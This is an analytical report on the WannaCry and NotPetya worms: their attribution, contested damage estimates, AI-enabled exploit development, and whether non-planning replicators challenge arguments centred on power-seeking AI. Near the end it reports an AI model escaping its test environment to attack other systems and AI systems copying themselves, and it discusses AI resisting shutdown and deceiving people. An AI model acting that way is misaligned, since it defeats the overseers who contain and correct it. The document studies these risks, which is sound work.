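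Banks recalled that Microsoft managed to break the encryption on Maersk's machines, but only one machine at a time, which was too slow to be useful. Steinberg and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that nobody could ever retrieve the data. The attackers may have made mistakes in the encryption, but this does not weaken the case that they meant to cause destruction, because they had provided no way to undo the damage.

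### Who was responsible

In December 2017 the US and British governments publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry. In September 2018 US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who they said worked for the North Korean government. Their evidence included code that WannaCry shared with earlier malware, as well as email accounts and Internet addresses that linked it to other attacks. North Korea denied involvement.

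In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The 2020 indictment charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* names four of them as developers of parts of NotPetya: Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin. Russia denied responsibility, and prosecutors have not proved the charges in court.

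### What people decided and what the code did

The table separates choices that the attackers made before release from events that needed no further decision by them.

| | Decisions before release | What followed from the code |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Use the leaked exploit; search random Internet addresses as well as local networks; quit if a certain domain answers; demand a ransom | Infections in at least 100 countries; disruption of hospitals that nobody had specifically targeted; payments that did not identify the victim; new copies quitting once the domain existed |
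| NotPetya | Enter through Ukrainian tax software; release it on the eve of a holiday; spread by stolen logins and exploits; encrypt files with no way to restore them | Spread from Odessa through Maersk's global network; infection of hospitals in Pennsylvania; infections at Russian state companies |

The second column also depended on other people's choices. For example, Maersk's managers had left its network open, and many NHS trusts had not installed the patch.

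Researchers disagree about whether NotPetya's attackers wanted to harm firms outside Ukraine. Steinberg and colleagues argue that Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti write that the attackers designed the worm to limit the damage to Ukraine. The design gives this second view some support, since NotPetya spread through connected networks and did not scan the whole Internet as WannaCry did. NotPetya also hit the Russian state companies Rosneft and Gazprom, which the attackers probably did not want.

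Any foreign company that paid tax in Ukraine might use M.E.Doc, and the attackers had collected the identity numbers of its users. They could easily have foreseen that the victims would include some multinational companies. They probably accepted this harm without choosing most of the firms that suffered it.

NotPetya's damage to Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites, is the clearest example of harm that nobody chose. The indictment describes no decision by the attackers to target the health system. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the worm reached its first computer there at 7:23 a.m. local time, just over two hours after the attackers began the release. It came through a connection to another organization's infected network, then stole staff logins and used them to spread. Heritage Valley lost its cardiology, radiology and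 surgery systems for about a week.

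## What worms have cost and how much worse they could be

NotPetya probably did about $10 billion of damage, and WannaCry between $1 billion and $4 billion. Nobody has added up all the victims' losses, so both estimates are extrapolated from the losses of a few companies and one health service, and from remarks by officials. The evidence for how much damage earlier worms did is even weaker.

### Why loss figures are unreliable

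A worm's victims pay people to clean or replace computers, and they lose sales while their systems are down. Their customers may lose sales too. The cleanup is a loss to society, but lost sales are harder to judge. When a shipping company can't take bookings, some customers go to a rival and others wait, so part of the lost income goes to the rival or reaches the company later.

It is also hard to know what people would have spent without the worm. *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a 2004 post to a mailing list for network operators, points out that some people rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year anyway, and questions how much a worm added to their costs.

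The same post lists totals from the security company mi2g, including $37.1 billion for SoBig, $22.6 billion for MyDoom and $8.8 billion for the Love Bug. All three spread by email and needed people to open an attachment. Halstead and Righetti found that many of the very large figures for worms before 2005 came from mi2g. The company used a private model that outsiders could not check, and critics argued that it had a financial reason to publish high numbers because such numbers attracted journalists and customers.

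The ten totals in the post add up to about $132 billion. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity of every kind cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, when far more business depended on computers. The comparison is loose because mi2g also counted losses outside the US, but it makes the totals hard to believe.

Estimates of the damage from a single worm also vary widely. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, figures for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source puts the damage from Melissa at more than $1 billion, while its author's plea agreement put it at more than $80 million.

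Halstead and Righetti also compared the trend in mi2g's data with the trend in an annual survey of American organizations, run with the FBI. Yearly damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003 according to mi2g's data, but only 1.6-fold according to the survey. If damage had grown from mi2g's 1999 figure at the survey's rate, the 2003 total would have been about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. The survey missed many costs, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the amount. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

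These figures persist partly because people reuse them. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled a widely used dataset of major cyberattacks, took the higher figure wherever sources disagreed because he wanted to show that cyberattacks cost less than many people feared, even on high estimates. His dataset lists SoBig at $65 billion and MyDoom at $67 billion, and readers can take those numbers without his warning that almost none of his sources explained their methods.

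Other totals come from multiplying a guessed cost per machine by a count of infected machines. Webster (2009), in *Conficker's estimated economic cost*, passed on an estimate of $9.1 billion for Conficker, or $200 million if the worm had infected only 200,000 machines. The lower figure is $1,000 per machine. At that rate, $9.1 billion would require about nine million infected machines, but the defenders' latest count was 3.5 million. A flat rate per machine is also doubtful because the worm left most of its hosts working.

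### Estimates for NotPetya and WannaCry

Company accounts are the firmest evidence of what NotPetya cost. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate that explains its method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who searched company filings and news reports for firms outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm had hit. They found eight, including Maersk, the drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx. The eight reported losses of $1.8 billion in total. Some of these losses were only delayed sales. For example, the cosmetics company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next.

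Crosignani and colleagues also identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected companies and compared each with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. Suppliers showed no clear effect, but customers' annual profit fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of assets, relative to the comparison firms. The customers, whose computers the worm may never have touched, lost about $7.3 billion. This is four times what the infected companies reported losing and brings the total to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

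The comparison could exaggerate this harm. Suppose a customer of Maersk loses $10 million in business to one of the comparison firms. Society has lost nothing, but the gap between the two firms has grown by $20 million. But the study also leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including Ukraine and the other missing victims would raise the total to roughly $17 billion. They cannot say how far the two errors cancel out, and settle on a figure near $10 billion.

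This matches the best-known figure, $10 billion, which came from Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. Bossert published no calculation, so the agreement adds little support.

A different method gives a much lower estimate. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing this by an estimated 500,000 infections gives about $1,100 per infection. Halstead and Righetti scaled that cost up for richer countries and got a world total of $2.6 billion. They trust this result less, with good reason. The infection count comes from one anonymous expert, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

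No comparable study exists for WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti assumed that a WannaCry infection cost no more than a NotPetya infection, which they put at about $17,000, because WannaCry did less damage to each computer. With 230,000 infections, that gives an upper limit of about $4 billion. They also extrapolated from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at £5.9 million, and got around $1 billion after several assumptions that they call highly subjective. The British health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If WannaCry had taken the same share of the world economy as it took of the NHS budget, the £5.9 million and £92 million figures would imply a global cost of between $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

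Even if WannaCry did only $1 billion in damage, that was about 7,000 times what its operators collected in ransom. These sums exclude harm to patients' health. They also understate the harm in Ukraine, where incomes were much lower, so the same loss in dollars hurt people more.

### Worst-case estimates

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both studied Slammer, tried to estimate the damage from the worst worm they considered plausible. Bekker (2004), in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, explains that they wanted to help society decide how much to spend on defence. Dawn reported that they imagined a state attacking through an unpublished vulnerability. The worm would attack common Windows services and carry a highly destructive payload. They put direct losses in the United States alone at $50 billion or more, and called their estimates "at best approximations".

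Halstead and Righetti, of the research organization the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked how much damage worse versions of the 2017 worms could have done. The real worms did less damage than they could have because Hutchins's domain registration halted most of WannaCry's spread after seven hours, NotPetya spread only through connected networks, and many people had already installed Microsoft's patch. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's main calculations alongside Weaver and Paxson's.

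| Estimate | Main assumptions | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson's worm | State attackers; unpublished flaw in Windows; direct US losses only | $50 billion or more |
| WannaCry with 2 to 13 more hours of growth | Infections double every 1.2 hours among 400 million vulnerable machines; constant cost per machine | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya, by share of GDP | The whole world loses 0.5 percent of GDP, as Ukraine's minister said Ukraine did | $408 billion |
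| NotPetya, by computers destroyed | The world loses 5 percent of its 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $50 billion |
| Scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's | A worm arrives by email and encrypts roughly 30 to 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

(For the destroyed computers, Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion, but their own inputs multiply to $50 billion.)

The range for WannaCry is so wide because the calculation extends exponential growth hour by hour. Real growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of new machines, but the slowdown would have done little to limit the spread. With a doubling time of 1.2 hours, the growth equation for random-scanning worms predicts that WannaCry would have infected half of the 400 million machines after about 13 more hours and 90 percent after about 17.

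Two other objections are more serious. People would have disconnected and patched computers during those hours, and costs do not rise in step with infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less. In the Lloyd's scenarios, each infected machine costs about $2,600, far below the $17,000 derived from NotPetya by Halstead and Righetti. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version of either worm could have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. They doubt that a similar worm would do more today, because newer versions of Windows and modern detection systems stop many such attacks.

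Joseph Carlsmith's definition of planning excludes worms like these. He counts failures of power-seeking AI as high-impact if they do more than $1 trillion of damage. NotPetya did about 1 percent of that, and the worst case would be about 10 percent. Only the longest extrapolations for WannaCry pass the threshold, and Halstead and Righetti reject those as too high. Fixed worms have caused large financial losses, but there is no good evidence that one worm could do more than $1 trillion of damage.

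### How AI could help people write worms

An AI system could make worms more dangerous without being part of one. A person could use the system to find a vulnerability and write an exploit, then release a worm that spreads by rules as fixed as Slammer's, with no further planning.

Halstead and Righetti study this possibility, but their estimates cover only worms that cannot change their own code by reasoning after release. This excludes the kind of worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), in which a model generates the attack logic as the worm runs. Halstead and Righetti focus on what they call elite exploits, such as EternalBlue. These exploits work without any action by the victim, let an attacker run any program with administrator privileges, and are effective against more than ten million systems.

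The case that elite exploits are the main obstacle starts with the record of who has released worms. Of the 17 major worms in Johansmeyer's dataset, 15 appeared between 1999 and 2008, and individuals probably wrote many of them. Email filters and automatic updates then made such attacks much harder. One change to Windows XP's update settings raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 percent to 90 percent. The only two major worms since 2008 followed the leak of the NSA's exploits.

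These exploits also seem hard to make. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, and brokers now offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If tens of thousands of hackers could make one on their own, the supply would grow and the price would collapse.

The leak is also evidence that an exploit is not enough to make a destructive worm. From April 2017 anyone could download EternalBlue, but only North Korea and Russia used it for highly destructive worms before most people had installed the patch. Another worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload and its author shut it down within weeks. Even WannaCry, which a state's hackers wrote, was full of mistakes. Presumably many people wanted to cause damage that spring but could not build the rest of a worm in time. Halstead and Righetti accept this, but they expect a model able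 to develop elite exploits to be good at the remaining programming too.

AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti think the risk would still rise for the first few weeks or months after a capable model became available, because AI can speed up writing patches more easily than installing them. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Installation now seems faster, and in the longer run developers could use the same models to remove flaws before they release software. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end.

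### GovAI's survey

To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied, though two of the experts answered a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts replied. The organizers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and they did not discuss their answers with each other.

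Survey respondents estimated the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data, with and without a hypothetical advance in AI. In the hypothetical, a study at the end of 2025 found that an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits, working alone and full time for three months. Anyone could download the model, which had no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without the advance | With the advance |
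|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same chance: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The estimated risk rises roughly three to five times on either measure. This ratio is more believable than the dollar estimates. The two such worms since 2009 did about $11 billion of damage in total, or less than $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the respondents' baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. Few respondents expected losses on Carlsmith's scale. Without the advance, the median estimate in both groups was about a 0.1 percent chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year.

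The report's second method builds up the risk from separate groups of attackers. For each group *i*, it multiplies the chance that the group could make a worm by the chance that some member would release it. This gives a probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

and the expected damage is P times the damage from one attack, which Halstead and Righetti put at between $1 billion and $150 billion. The next table gives some of the inputs from the second round, without the imagined advance. Each cell lists the median answers of the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

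| Group | Chance that at least one member would release such a worm if able | Chance that a member could develop an elite exploit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% |
| Teams of about ten | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% |
| States such as the US, China and Russia | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% |

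The groups agreed that many individuals would release a destructive worm but cannot make one. They also agreed that the leading states could make one but have reasons not to release it. They disagreed most about teams of ten. Halstead and Righetti gave a low figure because criminal gangs have avoided attacks that would bring the police after them. For example, Conficker spread so widely that its operators found the botnet too conspicuous to use for a major attack.

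The median estimates combine to give a chance of about 4 percent a year without the advance, nearly all of it from states. If nothing changes except that lone professionals' chance of developing exploits rises to 25 percent, the total rises to only 6 percent, because their estimated chance of managing the rest of the work is just 8 percent. The full model also uses new estimates of the other groups' abilities, and its results show additional expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

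The model probably understates the effect on individuals, because it treats everyone in a group as equally able. The survey's respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 professional hackers of this kind. If a quarter of 10,000 could develop an elite exploit and 8 percent of those could write the rest, 200 people could do both. Halstead and Righetti say in retrospect they would have included the number of attackers separately.

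The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping such a model behind a company's safeguards would lower the risk, as would giving defenders access four months before everyone else. Respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several thought that safeguards would stop only less skilled attackers, or that four months was too short to fix so much software.

### AI exploit development since the survey

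The median expert expected the imagined advance in about 2031 and the median superforecaster in about 2029. (Another part of the report puts each date a year later.) Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative because models improved so much in early 2026.

At the time of the survey, models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In early 2026 Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. In another test it wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. This is an important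 change for worms that depend on unpatched machines, since Code Red and Slammer appeared weeks or months after the patches for the flaws they exploited.

Mythos also came close to an elite exploit. It found a way to take full control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without any user action, but too few machines run FreeBSD to meet the ten-million requirement. In July 2026, according to the security company ReversingLabs, an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape its test environment and attack another company's systems.

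These results do not show that the survey's scenario has arrived. The scenario is about what a moderately skilled person could do alone in three months with an unrestricted model, whereas Anthropic's results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets. Anthropic had given Mythos only to about 150 vetted organizations when Halstead and Righetti wrote, and they could not rule out that a freely available model of the same ability, without safeguards, would make the scenario possible.

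## Do worms refute the view that dangerous AI must plan?

Computer worms with fixed code have done billions of dollars of damage without planning anything. One of the main arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic is about systems that plan, so worms are an obvious test of whether that focus is right.

### Why Carlsmith focuses on planners

Carlsmith argues in six steps that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. First, by 2070 people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that plan and understand what gaining power over humans would lead to. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive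 to use. Fourth, some systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until humans permanently lose control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps would come true at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

Planning matters because the argument's step about seeking power depends on it. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives. A system that can work out the consequences of its actions may conclude that more power would help it reach its objective, and that people who want to switch it off are an obstacle. It then has a reason to gain power and resist correction. Planning alone does not give a system this reason. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the board, so it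 cannot represent the consequences of being switched off.

Other technology does what Carlsmith calls passive damage. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it. He expects harm from AI systems that do not seek power to be easier to limit, because they can do only as much harm as their existing power allows and will not try to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became an existential one.

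Things that copy themselves do not fit neatly into this contrast, as Carlsmith acknowledges in a one-sentence footnote. He says that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imaginary tiny machines that turn everything around them into copies of themselves) are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, because they are optimized for self-replication, but that they "lack the relevant type of agency and intelligence".

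### The objection from worms

Someone who doubts that planning is so important could argue as follows:

1. Fixed worms do not plan.
2. Fixed worms have done serious harm in many countries, and defenders have sometimes been unable to stop them until most of the harm was done.
3. So a program can be dangerous on a large scale without planning.
4. An AI system could also run and copy itself without human help while planning nothing.
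5. So an AI system could be dangerous on a large scale without planning.

This argument refutes the claim that only planners are dangerous, but not the claim that only planners could permanently disempower humanity. To refute the second claim, it would also need the premise that harm from a program that does not plan could grow until people could never recover from it, and no worm has come close to causing harm on that scale.

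Carlsmith accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm, so he does not hold the first claim. His position is nearer to the second claim but weaker. He calls power-seeking "the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behavior", but says there are other reasons to worry about AI, including other ways it might cause an existential catastrophe. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, likewise treats power-seeking as one of several routes, alongside deliberate misuse and interactions between many AI systems.

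Worms weaken one of Carlsmith's reasons more than they weaken his conclusion. He expects the power a system already has to limit the harm it can do, but a worm's power grows as it spreads. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Control of that many computers is power in Carlsmith's sense, because attackers with very different aims could use it. Slammer gained that control by copying itself, not as a means to anything else, so a system can become more powerful without representing power as useful.

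His other reason was that people can correct a problem when nothing is working against them. Worms give this reason more support, as the replies to the objection show.

### Four replies to the objection

Defenders of the focus on planning can point out that the losses fell far short of a catastrophe. NotPetya's roughly $10 billion in damage is about 1 percent of Carlsmith's threshold, and even Maersk was taking bookings again within days.

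Past losses are not an upper limit, since Slammer had no payload and a lucky domain registration cut WannaCry short. But even Halstead and Righetti's worst case is only around a tenth of the threshold. The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who uses worms to predict an existential catastrophe. It doesn't show that programs without plans are safe, because losses well below the threshold can still be serious.

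Another reply is that people did the planning beforehand, so the worm is a stored plan and the dangerous planner is a person. Stuxnet is the best example, because it had a description of one uranium plant built in.

Human planning explains why the Morris worm and the Xerox program could spread, but not why they did harm. Morris planned the break-ins but almost certainly not the overload that did the harm. The Xerox experiment is an even clearer case, because Shoch and Hupp were not attacking anyone when their program crashed about 100 computers.

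Even when the reply fits the facts, it does not show that a dangerous AI must itself plan. Someone planned every technology that has ever failed, including the nuclear plants and aircraft that Carlsmith contrasts with power-seeking AI. If a person's planning before release is enough to make a worm dangerous, it could make a non-planning AI system dangerous too.

A third possible defence of the view is that worms stop when people patch or block them. A directory named "sh" kept out the Morris worm, and changing the IP address of the White House website defeated Code Red's attack on it. Every copy of a worm followed the same rules, so a measure that stopped one copy also stopped the others, whereas a planner could have looked for a way round it.

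Slammer infected most vulnerable machines before anyone filtered its traffic, so this defence can come too late. But the worm could not stop people from recovering afterwards. A fast worm could therefore do permanent harm only if the damage was irreversible from the start.

Finally, worms depend on flaws that people can remove. A worm whose code never changes can't find a new way in, so patching every vulnerable machine would end it. But people leave many flaws in place for years. Conficker was still on nearly a million computers six years after its release. Newly connected devices can also bring old flaws back, as Mozi's sudden growth in Pakistan suggests.

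These long-lived worms may make people look more helpless than they are. Conficker's author could no longer use most of its copies, so people had little reason to hurry. They did more about Code Red after it returned, although about a third of the machines it had infected still lacked the patch. People's neglect of a nuisance is only weak evidence that they would also neglect a threat to everyone.

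Together, the replies defend the view that planners are the most likely cause of a permanent catastrophe. They succeed mainly because worms have done limited damage and have not changed in response to what people did. Pathogens are a harder case because they have done more damage and do adapt to countermeasures.

### Why pathogens are a stronger objection

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. An influenza virus has no model of the world, and nobody designed the 1918 strain, so the harm did not depend on a human planner either. The virus also changes as it spreads, so people immune to one strain may catch a later one.

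Evolution can even produce behaviour that looks like strategy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that lives in the livers of grazing animals. It first infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke does not compare possible routes into a cow. The behaviour became common because flukes whose ants climbed the grass left more descendants.

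*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of a 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, makes a similar point with rabies. The virus evolved to manipulate mammals that are far more intelligent than it is, so an organism does not need superior intelligence to exploit another. This is a fair objection to the view that a system must outthink people to harm them.

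The reply about the size of the losses is therefore weaker for pathogens, and the reply about earlier planning does not apply to them. Pathogens also raise the possibility that replicators are hard to stop because they adapt, not because they plan.

A small calculation shows what adaptation can do. Suppose that a replicator has a million copies when people introduce a new defence, and that one of the copies happens to resist it. The number of ordinary copies halves every day, while the number of resistant copies doubles. After *t* days there are

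1,000,000 / 2ᵗ ordinary copies and 2ᵗ resistant copies

After ten days there are about a thousand ordinary copies and a thousand resistant ones. The total has fallen by 99.8 percent, and the defence appears to have worked. After twenty days there are about a million resistant copies and only about one ordinary copy, so the replicator would have been almost extinct without the single resistant copy.

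The 2026 paper draws the same lesson from antibiotics and pesticides. It argues that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever lets an organism escape it. A worm whose copies are all the same can get past a new defence only if its operators rewrite it.

But adaptation is not the only reason that replicators are hard to stop, as the following cases show.

| Replicator | Change in response to defences | What happened |
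|---|---|---|
| Slammer | None | Infected most vulnerable machines before anyone could respond |
| Conficker's early versions, after their author lost contact | None | Survived for years on unpatched machines |
| Smallpox | Too little to defeat the vaccine | Vaccination campaigns eradicated it by 1980 |
| Measles | Too little to defeat the vaccine | Still causes outbreaks where too few people are vaccinated |
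| Influenza | Frequent, by mutation | Manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine |

A good measles vaccine has existed for decades, but measles, like Conficker, persists because the defence does not reach everyone. Slammer was hard to stop because it spread so fast. Adaptation matters most when people have found a defence and applied it widely, because it determines whether the defence keeps working.

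Evolution and planning can both produce adaptation, but only a planner can foresee a defence. Evolution favours variants that survive the conditions they meet, so only luck would make them resistant to a drug that does not exist yet. A planner could act before people used a defence, for instance by hiding copies where defenders would not look or by interfering with the people developing it. An evolving replicator can be very hard to eradicate, but a capable planner might prevent people from making a serious attempt. Carlsmith is worried about this kind of active opposition.

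History fits this distinction, since pathogens have killed enormous numbers of people without permanently disempowering humanity. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that this is the normal pattern, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He expects that self-replicating AI systems in the wild would lead to a long arms race in which neither side won a final victory.

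A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies out too, but this is less reassuring for a self-copying AI system, because its host is a computer, not a person. Such a system would need people only as long as it relied on them to keep the computers and power stations running. There are also exceptions among living things. A fungal disease has probably wiped out dozens of species of frog and other amphibians since the 1970s, partly because it can survive in species that tolerate it.

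Boudry mentions another exception in a footnote, which is that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks that case is different because self-replicating AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones, and would not face only large, dumb animals. He may be right, but his exception is a species that plans, which supports Carlsmith's view that planners are a special kind of threat.

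### Harm from many systems at once

Some researchers argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single system plotting against people. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms into six types of risk according to who is responsible. The type depends on whether one group created the technology, whether that group expected a large effect, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state.

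Their scheme does not depend on whether a system plans, so worms fit into it easily. The Morris worm would count as technology with bigger effects than its creator expected. NotPetya would count as weaponization by a state, if the US charges against the Russian officers are true.

The type of harm for which no one in particular is responsible differs most from Carlsmith's scenario. In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. On paper, this loss exceeds Carlsmith's threshold, but people were able to reverse it, so the crash is better evidence that software can do sudden harm than that it can do permanent harm.

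To show how such harm could become permanent, Critch and Russell imagine a "production web". Companies adopt AI software that manages staff and makes business decisions. The most automated companies are faster and cheaper, so the others have to automate too or close. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms come to trade mostly with each other, until they can operate without people. Auditors cannot follow what the firms are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are using up resources such as farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

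In this story, people lose control although nobody has planned for them to, but the danger still involves planning. The story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and each company goes on pursuing objectives learned from human business leaders. Carlsmith's definition also allows a planner to consist of many parts that do not plan individually, so some observers might count the whole web as a planner. The story is a good argument against looking only for a single scheming system, but it gives little reason to ignore planning.

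Algal blooms, an example from Critch and Russell, are a purer case of a process without plans. They grow on sunlight and material from the surrounding water, without anyone running them, and sometimes release toxins that harm swimmers and sea life. But people can usually stay out of the water, and a bloom does not get better at reaching them.

They also argue that an AI system should take account of how many copies of it are running, and should usually act more cautiously when there are more. A chatbot can reasonably send one person to a park for lunch, but if a million copies do the same, the park will be overcrowded. Slammer caused a similar problem, since its copies together blocked the network links they all needed. The "worm watcher" at Xerox, which limited a worm's size, was an early safeguard of this kind.

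### Whether AI systems will evolve

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and countries will make AI systems evolve. He points out that natural selection does not require AI systems to copy themselves, as long as each generation resembles the one before. If one company's system succeeds and others imitate it, its traits become more common.

Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's system has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Other companies then copy the rival or lose business. Hendrycks expects many rounds of this to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems whose behaviour spreads their own traits at others' expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be, as the liver fluke is.

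Hendrycks's argument explains how AI systems could acquire dangerous traits that few people wanted, but it still relies on planning. The systems in his scenario deceive people and seek power, and he lists planning ability among the traits that could vary. Carlsmith could accept this whole account, in which selection gives the systems bad objectives and planning makes those objectives dangerous.

The 2021 paper *Robot Evolution* goes further, arguing that evolving robots with only the intelligence of animals could do significant harm because of their physical abilities, especially if large numbers of them cooperated as ants or wasps do. This is plausible, but nobody has released a population of robots that reproduce and evolve.

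The best-developed answer to Hendrycks is that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But they argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, whereas AI developers, customers and regulators choose systems for traits such as obedience and safety. Competition need not undermine this, since aircraft became safer in a competitive industry because passengers and regulators demanded it.

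Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to control than aircraft because it has many more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. They also agree with Hendrycks that if very intelligent AI systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, the danger to society could be grave.

The debate revived in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published the paper that used the rabies example. They distinguish between breeding, in which people control which systems reproduce, and an ecosystem, in which nobody does, and they fear that AI is moving towards the second. They also think the comparison with dogs and cattle is misleading. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they argue that breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI systems for greater intelligence will make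 them better at deceiving people and escaping control.

Boudry replies that programmers have been selecting chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs have become no harder to control. This is weak evidence because a chess program represents only the game. Even a perfect one could not work out how to avoid being switched off. The dispute is about systems with much broader models.

Boudry is more convincing about existing experiments. Müller and colleagues cite, for example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programming agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry points out that this is still breeding, because researchers chose the coding tests that determine which versions are better. He also argues that open distribution of AI models doesn't amount to blind selection, because thousands of users with different preferences are like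 thousands of dog breeders.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people judge a complex AI system by its behaviour in tests, and tests may miss failures that are rare but catastrophic. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers. Evolution did not produce this copying, but they think the copying could allow evolution outside human control to begin.

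In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders always selected animals by their visible traits, without understanding genes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that selection becomes blind when people do not understand what they are selecting, but it does not address the worry about rare failures. A developer who misjudges an AI system may release a very large number of identical copies, whereas a breeder's misjudgment produces one bad dog. Morris made a comparable error about one number in his program, and every copy of his worm inherited it.

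Both sides agree that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents into the wild, but they disagree about how urgent the danger is and how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that people who take this kind of precaution ignore what is lost by giving up a useful technology. He gives the example of countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots.

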